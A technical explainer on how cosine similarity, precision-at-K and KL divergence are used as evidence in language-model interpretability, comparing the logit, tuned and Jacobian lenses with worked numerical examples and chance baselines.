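# Cosine Similarity and Precision-at-K as Evidence for Interpretability Claims

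## What is compared: hidden states, token rankings and final predictions

Interpretability research on language models studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. A model passes text through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer produces vectors, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. One common way to interpret such a vector is to compare it with the model's final output, which is easy to read because it is a prediction of the next word. Researchers often make this comparison with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, or precision-at-K, which measures how much two ranked lists of words agree at the top. They then cite a high score as evidence for a claim about the model, such as that it had its answer halfway through its layers or that some layer contributes almost nothing.

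How strong a claim a score can support depends on what was compared, which in turn depends on how the model produces a word.

### From prompt to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes a prompt, such as "The capital of the country where the Louvre stands is", as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table, the embedding, gives each token a starting vector of d numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts d in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones.

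These vectors then go through the layers. A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier positions to later ones, which is how anything about "Louvre" can reach the position of "is". The other part, a small network called the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update from a normalised copy and adds that update to the original:

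h_l = h_{l−1} + a_l + m_l

Here h_l is the hidden state, the vector at one token position after layer l, while a_l and m_l are the updates from attention and from the MLP. Unrolled from the embedding h_0 to the last layer L, the final state is a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream, a name still in use. All the layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by adding the negative of what an earlier layer added.

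Under this additive design, an intermediate state and the final state have the same number of coordinates, and the final state is the intermediate one plus later updates. This makes the two easy to compare, but a direction that stands for "France" after layer 40 might not stand for "France" after layer 70. Individual coordinates don't provide a fixed reference either because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream along with every matrix that acts on it would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

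Three operations turn h_L into a prediction. The final normalisation rescales the vector, so that its overall length largely drops out. The unembedding matrix, W_U, has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that row with the normalised state is the token's raw score, its logit:

z = W_U norm(h_L)

The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one, which makes them all positive, and divides by the total, which makes them sum to one:

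p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit changes no probability. If the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for "London", "Paris" is about 7.4 times as likely, whatever the other tokens' logits are.

The model makes such a prediction at every position. The final state at "is" gives a distribution over the next token, and a competent model ranks "Paris" first. At "Louvre", the model predicts what follows that word, perhaps "stands" or "is". A hidden state at "Louvre" could therefore contain a lot of information about France and still have little similarity to the final output at that position.

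A researcher can also apply the last three operations to an intermediate state instead of h_L. This is the logit lens, the simplest of a family of methods called lenses, which turn an intermediate state into a ranking or distribution over tokens. *Finding the Words to Say* (Alammar, 2021) demonstrates the procedure on DistilGPT2, a small six-layer model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It lists the top-scoring tokens for each layer's state, so readers can see how the rank of the eventual output token changes from layer to layer.

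### Vectors, distributions, lists

Researchers can compare an intermediate state with the final one as hidden vectors, as sets of logits or probabilities, or as lists of top tokens. Cosine similarity suits hidden vectors because it needs only two vectors of the same dimension and no vocabulary. Precision-at-K suits the lists because it depends only on which tokens rank in the top K. For probabilities, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one distribution differs from another.

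Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four tokens, and a lens reads its hidden state at "is" after layer 40.

| Token | Final logit | Final probability | Layer-40 logit | Layer-40 probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.26 |
| London | 3 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.03 |
| France | 2 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.70 |
| the | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |

With p for the final distribution and q for the one at layer 40, the KL divergence is

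KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The KL divergence is the sum, over all tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio of the final probability to the layer 40 probability, weighted by the final probability. It is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Here it is 1.00, using natural logarithms. Nearly all of this, 0.98, comes from "Paris", to which layer 40 assigns too little probability. Layer 40 assigns far too much to "France", but that token has a weight of only 0.04. Swapping p and q gives 1.62, because "France" then has most of the weight. A KL figure is therefore ambiguous without a stated direction.

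The token lists give a coarser comparison. The final top two tokens are "Paris" and "London", and the layer-40 top two are "France" and "Paris". The lists share one of their two tokens, but their top-ranked tokens differ.

Each step from a hidden state to a list of its top K tokens discards information. Normalisation removes most of the information about the vector's length, the softmax removes any constant added to all the logits, and the list omits the margins between tokens and everything below rank K. Identical hidden states always produce the same list under the same lens, but quite different hidden states can produce it too.

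Researchers often report several of these measures together. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used one of each kind on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, mostly with ten maths problems as input. Around the middle of the network, the KL divergence between the logit-lens distribution and the final one began to fall, and the overlap between their top-five token lists began to rise. The cosine similarity changed sign at about the same depth, but it compared each layer's update with the residual stream it was added to, while the other two measures compared intermediate predictions with final ones. The three results therefore don't necessarily confirm one another. The term "cosine similarity across layers" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to this comparison or to one between intermediate and final hidden states.

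### The unspoken step

Unlike a prompt such as "The capital of France is", the Louvre prompt doesn't mention France. The obvious route to the answer is for the model to identify the country where the Louvre stands and then find that country's capital. On that route, "France" is an intermediate concept, which the model must work out but which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) calls such prompts two-hop queries. In its terms, the Louvre would be the source entity, France the bridge entity and Paris the target entity. It also singles out two token positions. The end of the source entity's name is the natural place to look for France, and the end of the whole prompt is the natural place to look for Paris.

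A model could go straight from the Louvre to Paris without using "France", because the museum is in Paris and many texts mention the two together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) calls this a subject–object shortcut, in which the model predicts an object that often occurs alongside the subject, whatever relation the question asks about. In a relation–object shortcut, the wording of the relation alone favours certain answers. A model may be using a shortcut if it can answer correctly from only part of the query. Since the output "Paris" doesn't prove that the model used "France", the Louvre prompt is a rather poor test item, though it is useful as an illustration.

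### Four kinds of claim

Similarity scores turn up in support of at least four kinds of claim. On the Louvre prompt they would run as follows.

1. The prediction is already formed at layer l: "By layer 60 the model has arrived at Paris."
2. A layer or component does little: "Without layer 61 the answer would still be Paris."
3. A state contains an intermediate concept: "The state after layer 40 carries France."
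4. The model uses that content: "The answer is Paris because that state carries France."

The claims on this list need increasingly strong evidence, and many of the problems with these metrics come from using a score that supports one claim as evidence for a later one.

The claim that a prediction has already formed is close to a claim that an earlier layer's output resembles the final one, so similarity scores are reasonable evidence for it. The match should also persist through all the remaining layers, and it can fail very late. Alammar gave a small model "The keys to the cabinet" and tracked the ranks of "are" and "is" as the next token. Five layers ranked "is" higher, and only the last layer ranked "are" higher.

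To say that a layer does little is to predict that removing it would change little. A high cosine similarity between the states before and after the layer makes this plausible, but even a small update can change the top-ranked token from "London" to "Paris". Ablation tests the prediction directly by removing the layer and measuring how the output changes. When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B, they found that layers in the second half had a weak influence on what later layers computed, and hardly any for subsequent tokens. Yet those late layers were as important as the early ones for predicting the current token. Whether they "do little" depends on which of these effects is meant, and a similarity score doesn't distinguish between them.

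Agreement with the final output is the wrong measure for a claim that a state contains an intermediate concept. In the table above, the top token at layer 40 differs from the final prediction because it is the intermediate concept, "France". A lens that found only "Paris" at that layer would score better on agreement but reveal less. The researcher has to know beforehand which concept to look for and show that it ranks higher than it would by chance or through loose association with words in the prompt.

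The claim that the model uses the concept needs still more evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside* for probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. A successful probe is evidence that the model encodes the property, but not that the model uses it, because a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer draws on. The same applies to a token that a lens ranks first.

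Intervening on the content itself can show whether the model uses it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Their lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged, the top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps made the matching new answer the top one in 70% of trials. The equivalent test for the Louvre would be to swap France with Italy and check whether the model answers "Rome".

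If "Paris" stayed on top, the result would be ambiguous. The model might have taken the shortcut from Louvre to Paris, or it might hold France in a second form that the swap missed. Barez and colleagues likewise note that unchanged behaviour after removing information does not prove that the model wasn't using it, because redundant copies or other pathways may have preserved the result. They therefore test necessity and sufficiency separately. A component is necessary to the extent that ablating it lowers performance, and sufficient to the extent that performance survives replacing everything else with reference values.

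Even within a single experiment, a lens can reveal a concept without showing that the model uses it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages, including one in Spanish, and four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the text, or say whether the text switches language partway through. The language's name appeared in the lens at comparable rates in all four tasks. Swapping the concept "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and changed its choice of author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence.

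## How an intermediate state is turned into a token prediction

The logit lens is one of four main lenses, all of which have the same form:

q_l = softmax(W_U norm(M_l h_l + b_l))

M_l is a d × d matrix and b_l is a vector of d numbers. Together they convert the state at layer l into a stand-in for a final-layer state, which then goes through the model's final normalisation, unembedding and softmax. The lenses differ in how researchers choose M_l and b_l.

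| Lens | M_l | b_l | Source of the map | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | I (identity) | 0 | None needed | Layer l already uses the final layer's coordinates |
| Least-squares map | A_l | 0 | Regression of final states on layer-l states | The final state is roughly a linear function of h_l |
| Tuned lens | A_l | b_l | Training to match the final output distribution | An affine map can recover the eventual prediction from h_l |
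| Jacobian lens | J_l | 0 | Average of derivatives over ordinary text | The average effect of a small change shows what a direction stands for |

### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, applying it to GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) derives it from the running sum by setting every update after layer l to zero. The lens therefore gives the prediction the model would make without those updates.

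That is a good approximation near the end of the network, where few updates remain. Further back, it works only if the layers in between preserve the coordinates. *U-Space* (2026) similarly says that the lens treats everything between the state and the unembedding as the identity. Training does not require the layers to preserve the coordinates. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that a layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the layers that come next. Only the last layers have to line up with W_U.

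Suppose a model has two-dimensional states, and W_U scores "France" by the first coordinate and "Paris" by the second. Layer 40 stores France in the second coordinate instead, and later layers swap the two coordinates. A layer-40 state of (1, 3) then contains mostly France, but the logit lens scores "France" 1 and "Paris" 3. A lens whose matrix performs the swap turns the state into (3, 1) and ranks "France" first. The normalisation divides both coordinates by the same number, so it doesn't affect the order.

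In 2023, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, two open models from 2022, its top token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. At the input token "Louvre", for example, such a lens would return "Louvre" instead of a plausible next word.

On GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens also had a large systematic bias. A lens is unbiased if the average probability it gives each token over a large body of text matches the average in the final output, even if it is wrong at individual positions. The KL divergence between these two averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

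Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for the logit lens's failures. First, later updates aren't zero on average, so the model may rely on their average as a constant, which the logit lens leaves out. Second, the coordinates drift from layer to layer. The researchers compared the hidden states' covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together, and found that the matrices were less alike when the layers were farther apart. A few coordinates with extremely high variance add to the problem because they appear at some layers and not others. In Pythia 12B, two of them first appear at layer 4.

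### Fitted maps

Researchers can correct for both problems by fitting the map to data. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, used linear regression. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through GPT-2, picked one random position in each and recorded the hidden state there at every layer. For each layer they then found the matrix A_l that minimises the total squared distance between the mapped states and the true final states:

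Σ_s ‖A_l h_l(s) − h_L(s)‖²

Here s runs over the sentences. They applied the final normalisation and unembedding to A_l h_l to get tokens. On held-out sentences, the fitted matrices approximated later states better than the unchanged states did in both GPT-2 and BERT, an older model that fills in masked words. For most pairs of layers in BERT, the unchanged state failed completely as an approximation of the later one, which is further evidence that layers don't share coordinates.

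The regression uses only the state at one position, so it can reproduce what attention later brings in from other positions only to the extent that this information correlates with that state. Squared distance is also an awkward objective for predicting tokens, because it penalizes an error in a direction that barely affects any logit as much as an equally large error in the direction that separates "Paris" from "London".

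Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's output distribution instead. Its map is affine: it multiplies the intermediate state by a matrix A_l and adds a constant vector b_l. The matrix corrects for the change of coordinates, and the vector stands in for the average of the missing updates. Training keeps the model frozen and chooses A_l and b_l to minimise the average of KL(p ‖ q_l), where p is the model's final distribution and q_l is the lens's distribution. It starts from the identity map, which makes the tuned lens the same as the logit lens, and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, roughly 66 million tokens in total.

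The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and consistently predicted the next token better. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, with a modest loss. The loss was larger where the layers' covariance matrices were less similar (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78), as expected if the map corrects for drifting coordinates.

### The Jacobian lens

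A fitted map predicts the final state or output from h_l, the state at layer l. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is instead based on how the final state changes when h_l changes. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, the entry in row i and column j is how much coordinate i of a final-layer state changes per unit of a very small change in coordinate j of h_l.

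Through attention, a change at position t affects the final states not only at t but at every later position t'. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians over all such pairs of positions and over many prompts:

J_l = mean over prompts, t and t' ≥ t of ∂h_{L,t'} / ∂h_{l,t}

The default sample was 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data. This gives one matrix J_l per layer, and the lens is softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l)).

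Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that, to fit the lens, researchers run the model forward once per prompt and then backward once for each of the d output coordinates. With d = 4,096 and 1,000 prompts, this takes about four million backward passes, although software can batch them. Researchers need to fit the lens only once per model, and mapping a state afterwards takes a single matrix multiplication.

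According to Gurnee and colleagues, averaging over many contexts separates the model's general tendency to output a concept from how it uses that concept in one particular context. On the Louvre prompt, strengthening "France" at layer 40 might make "Paris" more likely, because the question asks for a capital. In a text about wine or football, the same change would make other words more likely.

The logit lens is the special case J_l = I. In the reference code, Petrowitsch and colleagues note, the Jacobians for the later positions are summed rather than averaged. For sequences of equal length, this is the same as averaging over all pairs except for a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. With the sum, the matrix splits into two parts:

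J_l = I + D_l

The identity comes from the state's direct path along the residual stream, and D_l comes from the state's effects on later updates. The logit lens omits D_l. The identity accounts for much of the matrix, judging by *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, an individual developer's set of lenses for an open model. When the developer sent the same random directions through the lenses of a trained model and a randomly initialised one, the results had a cosine similarity of 0.509. With the identity's contribution subtracted, the similarity was 0.008.

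The J-lens makes two approximations. It applies a derivative, which describes very small changes, to the whole state, and it uses the same average matrix in every context. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, says the averaging is crude and likely to miss some concepts and produce false positives for others. Gurnee and colleagues found the output noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

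The J-lens output also means something different from the output of the other lenses. Because J_l covers later positions as well as the current one, a high-ranking token is one that the state tends to make the model say at some point, not necessarily next. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study whether models recognise danger, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) both warn against reading the J-lens distribution as a next-token prediction. Low overlap between a J-lens list and the model's final top tokens therefore does not indicate a fault in the lens.

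### Every score measures the lens as well as the state

Any score computed from a lens's output depends on both the state and the map. Even a plain cosine similarity between h_l and h_L makes the same assumption as the logit lens, because it compares the two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

A low score may mean that the state lacks the information or that the map is poor. In the two-coordinate example, the logit lens ranked "France" last although the state contained mostly France. The score may also be low because the concept has no token of its own. When Gurnee and colleagues used a prompt whose unstated step was photosynthesis, the J-lens's closest match was the fragment "phot".

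States also contain information that has little to do with the next word. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple shapes and asked whether a certain object was there. Probes on the hidden states almost perfectly recovered the colours of the other objects, which the question never mentioned. The final logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly reflected things that affected the answer, such as noise in the image. Tuned-lens logits from across the layers generally retained more information about the other objects than an equal number of final logits did. Information that seems absent from the output can therefore still be present in the state, and how much of it is recovered depends on the method.

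A high score is also ambiguous, because it may come from the map rather than the state. For example, a tuned lens with A_l = 0 returns the same distribution for every state. If b_l is chosen so that this distribution favours common tokens such as "the", the lens would agree with the final output more often than a random ranking would, without using the state.

Real tuned lenses come close to this in early layers. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity. When they removed the constant vector b_l, its output became nearly the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage at those layers therefore came from a vector that was the same for every input. A lens with only this constant is a useful baseline for a tuned-lens score, because any agreement beyond it must depend on the state.

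The matrix can also supply answers itself. A map's capacity is how much it can learn for itself, and a tuned lens for a model with d = 4,096 has nearly 17 million adjustable numbers per layer. Belrose and colleagues limit this capacity by reusing the model's own unembedding. A new unembedding for each layer would need a row for every token, or 50,000 to more than 250,000 rows in the models they studied. They also train the lens to match the model's predictions instead of the true next words, so training doesn't reward it for learning information that the model lacks. However, the final prediction reflects the computation in all of the model's layers, so a lens at layer 40 can learn to predict the results of later layers.

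Suppose a regression has ten training positions, and the layer-40 state contains France at five of them. At four of those five, and nowhere else, a later layer copies "Paris" from earlier in the text. The regression gives France a weight of 4/5 = 0.8 towards "Paris". On a new prompt, a lens built from this regression will raise "Paris" whenever the state contains France, even if no layer has yet computed Paris. The corresponding Jacobian entry is 0, because strengthening France at layer 40 doesn't affect what the later layer copies. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues more generally that regression picks up concepts that later layers tend to compute in the same contexts, while the Jacobian more closely reflects what the state contains now.

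Training on KL divergence encourages such guesses. In the earlier four-token example, moving probability from "France" to "Paris" at layer 40 would lower the loss, even if the state contains France. Gurnee and colleagues report that tuned lenses tend to skip ahead to the output in this way.

The J-lens isn't trained to predict anything, so it has no such incentive. The newer J++-lens keeps only part of this advantage. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a method that sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster and combines the eight matrices using fitted weights. The fitting favours weights that make the lens show a known intermediate step on labelled tasks. Eight weights per layer can memorise few answers, but a high score on similar tasks is partly due to the fitting.

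### Choices that change a score

Two researchers who apply the same lens to the same model can get different scores because of details that papers often leave to an appendix.

RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides a state h by f(h) = ‖h‖/√d and then rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. Ignoring the learned factors, suppose the raw scores of "Paris" and "London" differ by 6 and f(h) is 3. The logits then differ by 2, so "Paris" is 7.4 times as likely. If the next layer adds a large vector perpendicular to the direction that separates the two tokens, and f(h) doubles to 6, the logits differ by only 1 and the ratio falls to 2.7, even though the difference between the raw scores hasn't changed. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) derive this indirect effect in *Surrogate Fidelity*, but it was small when they measured it by deleting sentences from prompts.

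The order of operations matters for similar reasons. All four lenses apply the map and then normalise. If a researcher normalises first, the mapped vector no longer has the standard length, and all the logits grow or shrink together. This scaling may leave the token ranking unchanged, but it changes the probabilities and any KL divergence computed from them. The learned factors can also change the ranking.

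Mistakes about which layer a state comes from are hard to notice. "Layer 20" should mean the state after layer 20, but code can just as easily capture the state that enters it. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* initially made this mistake and got vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to a published lens, close enough that the difference could be mistaken for noise. The corrected code reached 0.9984, after four wrong attempts that all gave plausible output. Layer numbers can also mislead readers. Gurnee and colleagues rescale theirs to run from 0 to 100, so their layer 58 is 58% of the way through the model.

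A simple check of the code is to set J_l to the identity and compare the output with the logit lens's. The two outputs matched exactly in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an informal test by a self-described beginner. This check catches errors in the normalisation and unembedding, but not in the computation of J_l.

The target layer varies too. The J-lens formula refers to the last layer, but Gurnee and colleagues stop at the one before it by default, because including the last layer sometimes made the output noisier. Belrose and colleagues kept the last layer in the lens for GPT-Neo and left it out for GPT-2. When the last layer is kept, some of the model's own computation helps decode the state.

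Researchers also have to choose which token positions to include when fitting a J-lens. The reference code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because they act as attention sinks, positions that draw a lot of attention whatever they contain, and their states have unusual statistics. In the GPT-2 test, the model's own top token had an average rank in the early layers' J-lens output of 8,320 with no positions skipped, 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped. Gurnee and colleagues found much smaller differences when they varied other parts of the recipe on Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, they measured how well the lens recovered intermediate concepts, so the contrast could come from the models, the settings or the metric.

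The amount of text used to fit a lens varies widely. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 passages from Wikipedia, *Silent Alarm* used 100 prompts and the Olmo developer used 25 documents. Two Olmo lenses that the developer fitted on separate sets of 25 documents had a cosine similarity of 0.987, so if two lenses of this kind are more similar than that, the difference between them may be sampling noise.

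Researchers often fit a lens on a base model and reuse it after further training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* applies one J-lens, fitted on the Olmo 3 base model, to that model and three later versions of it. Results from the tuned lens give this practice some support. Belrose and colleagues moved a lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on it, and found that the divergence from the final output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text. Even so, a score may change between two versions of a model because the states changed or because the lens fits one version less well.

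## Cosine similarity: what it ignores and what counts as high

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For u = (4, 3) and v = (3, 4), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Whether 0.96 is high depends on the typical cosine between unrelated vectors from the same source. For hidden states, that can be anything from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

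### What changes a cosine

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by the transformations that leave them unchanged. Rotation and uniform rescaling leave cosine similarity unchanged, but it usually changes if the origin shifts or if a linear change of coordinates stretches some directions more than others.

Doubling the length of a hidden state doesn't change its cosine similarity to any other vector. This is suitable for comparing predictions, since the final normalisation removes the length. But length affects how far a later update turns the state, so the same update can turn two states with a cosine of 1 by quite different amounts. For example, a perpendicular update of length 10 turns a state of length 10 by 45 degrees and a state of length 100 by about 6 degrees.

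Rotating both vectors together also leaves their cosine similarity unchanged. For example, rotating a model's whole residual stream changes the coordinates but not the cosine between two states from the same layer. Cosines between states from different layers are less reliable, because the coordinates may have drifted between those layers.

Shifting the origin can change a cosine drastically. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine of 0.96, although the difference between the vectors is unchanged. A tuned lens also adds a constant vector, b_l, so states can look more alike after the lens than before it for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

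Stretching coordinates by different amounts also changes cosines. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but tripling the first coordinate gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. In the residual stream, one generally can't stretch states unequally and undo the effect elsewhere in the model, because RMSNorm divides each state by its length, which rotation preserves but unequal stretching doesn't.

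The attention part has no such protection. Each position produces a query and a key, and the dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much information moves between them. Tripling the first coordinate of every key and dividing the first coordinate of every query by three changes none of these dot products, so the model behaves as before, but the cosines between keys change. Yao and colleagues apply this argument to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two versions of a model with identical outputs could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues dispute only that the cosines explain the model's computation, not that KeyDiff works in practice.

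Rescaling the coordinates can also change the cosine between a probe and a steering vector, which is a vector that researchers add to a hidden state to change the model's behaviour. Both are lists of d numbers, but rescaling affects them differently. Suppose both are (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. If the first coordinate of every hidden state triples, the steering vector must become (3, 1) to have the same effect, while the probe must become (1/3, 1) to give the same reading. Their cosine is then 0.6.

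### When training leaves cosines undetermined

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied this kind of freedom in recommender systems. Their models learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. One common training objective depends only on these dot products, so rescaling the coordinates of the user vectors doesn't change its value as long as the item vectors get the inverse rescaling.

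Some rescalings of the user and item matrices change the cosines between items without changing the predictions. In one special case, such a rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, so each item is similar only to itself. In a simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable choices of scaling produced very different patterns of item similarity. A second objective, which penalises the size of the user and item matrices separately, determines the cosines uniquely, but whether those values best capture meaning is an open question.

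This result is about linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but they didn't test any. In a language model, the closest parallel is the last step before the logits. Doubling the final normalisation's first learned factor and halving the first column of W_U leaves every logit unchanged, unless the model also uses W_U as its input embedding. Adding the same vector to every row of W_U changes the logits but not the probabilities, because every logit moves by the same amount. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the general case, in which any invertible matrix can replace the doubling. The model's predictions therefore don't determine the cosine between the rows for "Paris" and "London". Cosines between hidden states before the final normalisation don't have this particular ambiguity.

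*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), an unreviewed reply to Steck and colleagues, argues that the problem comes from the training, not the metric. Keeping the vectors at unit length throughout training removes the freedom to rescale. Normalising them afterwards is too late, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions. Most language models do not constrain the rows of W_U in this way.

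The cosines in a trained model are still meaningful, because training produces one particular set of weights and the angles between its vectors are facts about those weights. Yao and colleagues accept this but add that a researcher who wants to draw a more general conclusion should show that the angles are stable across training runs.

### What chance gives

If v is a random direction in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely, its cosine with a fixed direction u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Rotating both so that u lies along the first axis doesn't change the cosine, which then equals v_1, the first coordinate of the unit vector v. This coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d, which is the variance of v_1.

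The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 at d = 4,096 and 0.036 at d = 768, the size of the smallest GPT-2. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that the angles between random directions cluster around 90 degrees and approach a normal distribution as the dimension grows. About 95% of random pairs at d = 4,096 therefore have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03, and even a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above the mean of zero.

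That yardstick applies to a comparison that the researcher chose beforehand. Often the researcher instead compares a state with every token's vector and reports the closest. The probability that a normal variable exceeds t standard deviations is roughly exp(−t²/2), so among N random candidates about N exp(−t²/2) will exceed t. This number falls to 1 when t = √(2 ln N), which puts the largest of N random cosines at about

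√(2 ln N / d)

For 128,000 tokens and d = 4,096, this comes to 0.076. The approximation is a little generous, and the typical maximum is nearer 0.07.

Suppose a direction at layer 40 has a cosine of 0.07 with the vector for "France". If the researcher picked "France" in advance, this is strong evidence, because a random direction would have a cosine at least that high only about four times in a million. But it is almost no evidence if "France" was chosen as the best match among 128,000 tokens, since about two in five random directions would have a match at least as good.

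The highest cosine expected by chance rises slowly as the search widens. For a search over 80 layers as well as 128,000 tokens, the formula gives 0.089. Cai and colleagues derive a squared cosine of about (4 ln n − ln ln n)/d for the closest pair among n random vectors, which gives a cosine of about 0.10 for 128,000 vectors at d = 4,096.

All these figures assume that every direction is equally likely. If unrelated states vary equally in 100 directions and hardly at all in the other 3,996, the standard deviation of their cosines is 1/√100 = 0.1 instead of 0.016. Real hidden states usually deviate even more from this assumption, because their average cosine isn't zero.

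### How a shared part inflates the score

Suppose two vectors are the sum of a common part c and a part of their own. Each own part has length 1 and is perpendicular to c and to the other own part, while c has length r. The dot product of the two vectors is then r², and each has a squared length of r² + 1, so

cos = r² / (r² + 1)

The two vectors have nothing in common apart from c, but at r = 3 their cosine is 0.9. If the own parts do resemble each other, with a cosine of s between them, the overall cosine becomes (r² + s)/(r² + 1). The shared part squeezes the whole range of s into a narrow band near 1:

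| Length of shared part, r | Opposite own parts (s = −1) | Unrelated own parts (s = 0) | Identical own parts (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

When the shared part of two vectors is three times as long as each vector's own part (r = 3), a rise in their cosine from 0.90 to 0.95 means that the cosine between their own parts has risen from 0 to 0.5. The same rise means much less when there is no shared part. This effect applies to cosines between states at successive layers, because those states share most of the residual stream.

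*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* gives a clear example, though it is one developer's measurement at one layer. The raw cosine of 0.509 between a random and a trained network matches the formula at r ≈ 1, so the identity's contribution was about as long as what each network added to it. Subtracting that contribution removed the shared part exactly, so the cosine fell almost to zero. The developer had lenses from 24 checkpoints across training and warns that raw cosines would badly understate how much the lens changed between checkpoints. After the subtraction, the results also moved steadily in one direction during training.

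### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

Hidden states often have a large component in common. Researchers measure its effect by averaging the cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen pairs of tokens. When the average is well above zero, the states are anisotropic, meaning they point in some directions more than others.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all models from 2018 or 2019 with 768 dimensions. They used 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. Because a cosine is a sum over coordinates, they could work out how much each coordinate contributes:

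contribution of coordinate i = u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

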